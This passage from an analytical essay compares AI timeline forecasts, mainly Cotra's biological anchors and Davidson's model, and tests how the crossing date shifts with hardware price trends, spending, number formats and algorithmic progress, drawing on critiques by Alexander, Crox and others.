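4. Spending reaches 1% of US GDP in about 2042, if GDP was $24 trillion in 2025 and grows 3% a year. From then on the total is 0.84 doublings a year.
5. The computation becomes affordable in late 2046, not far from the median year of 2052 that Cotra's full model gives.

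Changing one input at a time gives the following dates.

| Change to the example | Crossing date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2046 | – |
| Starting FLOP per dollar doubled (an FP8 peak in place of FP16) | Mid-2045 | 1.2 years earlier |
| Starting FLOP per dollar cut to an eighth (the V100 in FP32) | Early 2050 | 3.6 years later |
| Starting FLOP per dollar of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (Cotra's 2022 revision) | Late 2042 | 3.9 years earlier |
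| Price of computation halves every 4.1 years (the tournament) | Mid-2051 | 4.9 years later |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Mid-2035 | 11.1 years earlier |

The slower halving time has a larger effect than any error in the starting level, because it adds to the gap every year. The effect was even larger when the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the tournament's inputs together into Cotra's full model, which moved the median date for TAI to about 2090. The main cause was the superforecasters' much lower forecast for spending, which they expected to double only every 8.4 years. The second was the slower fall in prices they predicted.

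### Crox, Alexander and the larger error

Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's by accounting for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to compare the model's inputs with what had happened since 2020. Alexander also applied the comparison to Cotra's report.

Both forecasters came close on the growth of spending and of FLOP per dollar, but left out longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI measured at about 200%. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers and a lower estimate of the computation needed into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved to about 2030.

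Actual growth in effective compute was 3.0 times the forecast rate (10.7 / 3.6). The algorithmic error accounts for a factor of 2.3 (3.0 / 1.3), or about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Spending, chip prices and longer runs together account for the remaining factor of 1.3 a year. The algorithmic error compounded at 2.3-fold a year, so it grew as large as a 15-fold unit error in a little over three years.

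Alexander's judgement that FLOP per dollar was nearly right doesn't depend much on the unit, because it concerns the growth rate. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years means 32% growth a year. The FP32 series in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* (2022) grew at almost the same rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 series grew 41% a year, and Epoch AI's series since 2023 grew 49%. Over five years these rates multiply FLOP per dollar by 4 to 7, so the choice of series changes the result by less than a factor of 2. But comparing growth rates doesn't test the starting level, and Cotra concluded that hers was nearly 10 times too low.

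The algorithmic error came from relying on a single study and then assuming slower progress than it found. In that study, the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three years because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would be faster than progress towards TAI. Alexander argues the opposite, since researchers had already found the easy improvements for an old image task. In the worked example, keeping the 16 months would have moved the crossing date about six years earlier, a bigger shift than her tenfold correction to the hardware price caused. A reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that none of her 2022 updates simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

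Algorithmic progress and FLOP per dollar also have to use the same unit. If a forecaster rates chips at their NVFP4 speed, each operation does only about 0.75 times as much useful work as a BF16 operation in a mixed-precision run such as Nemotron 3 Ultra's, and the algorithmic input has to include that loss. Better rounding methods then count as algorithmic progress, because they make each 4-bit operation more useful. Taking the hardware trend from a 4-bit series and the algorithmic trend from models trained in 16 bits leaves out the loss and overstates effective compute by about a third.

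A forecast depends less on its hardware input when algorithms improve faster. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and her inputs give this some support. With them, if chips stopped getting cheaper in 2025, the crossing date in the example would move from late 2046 to 2066. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, the same halt would delay it by only two years, from mid-2035 to mid-2037.

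In 2022, Barnett mainly criticized Cotra for using single values for prices, spending and algorithms, which left the uncertainty in all three out of her final probabilities. Marius Hobbhahn, who later regretted basing Epoch AI's price trend on FP32, made the same criticism. In the example, raising the growth rate of FLOP per dollar from 30% to 49% a year moves the crossing date from early 2047 to late 2042 with Cotra's algorithmic progress. With 3-fold algorithmic progress, it moves the date by less than ten months.
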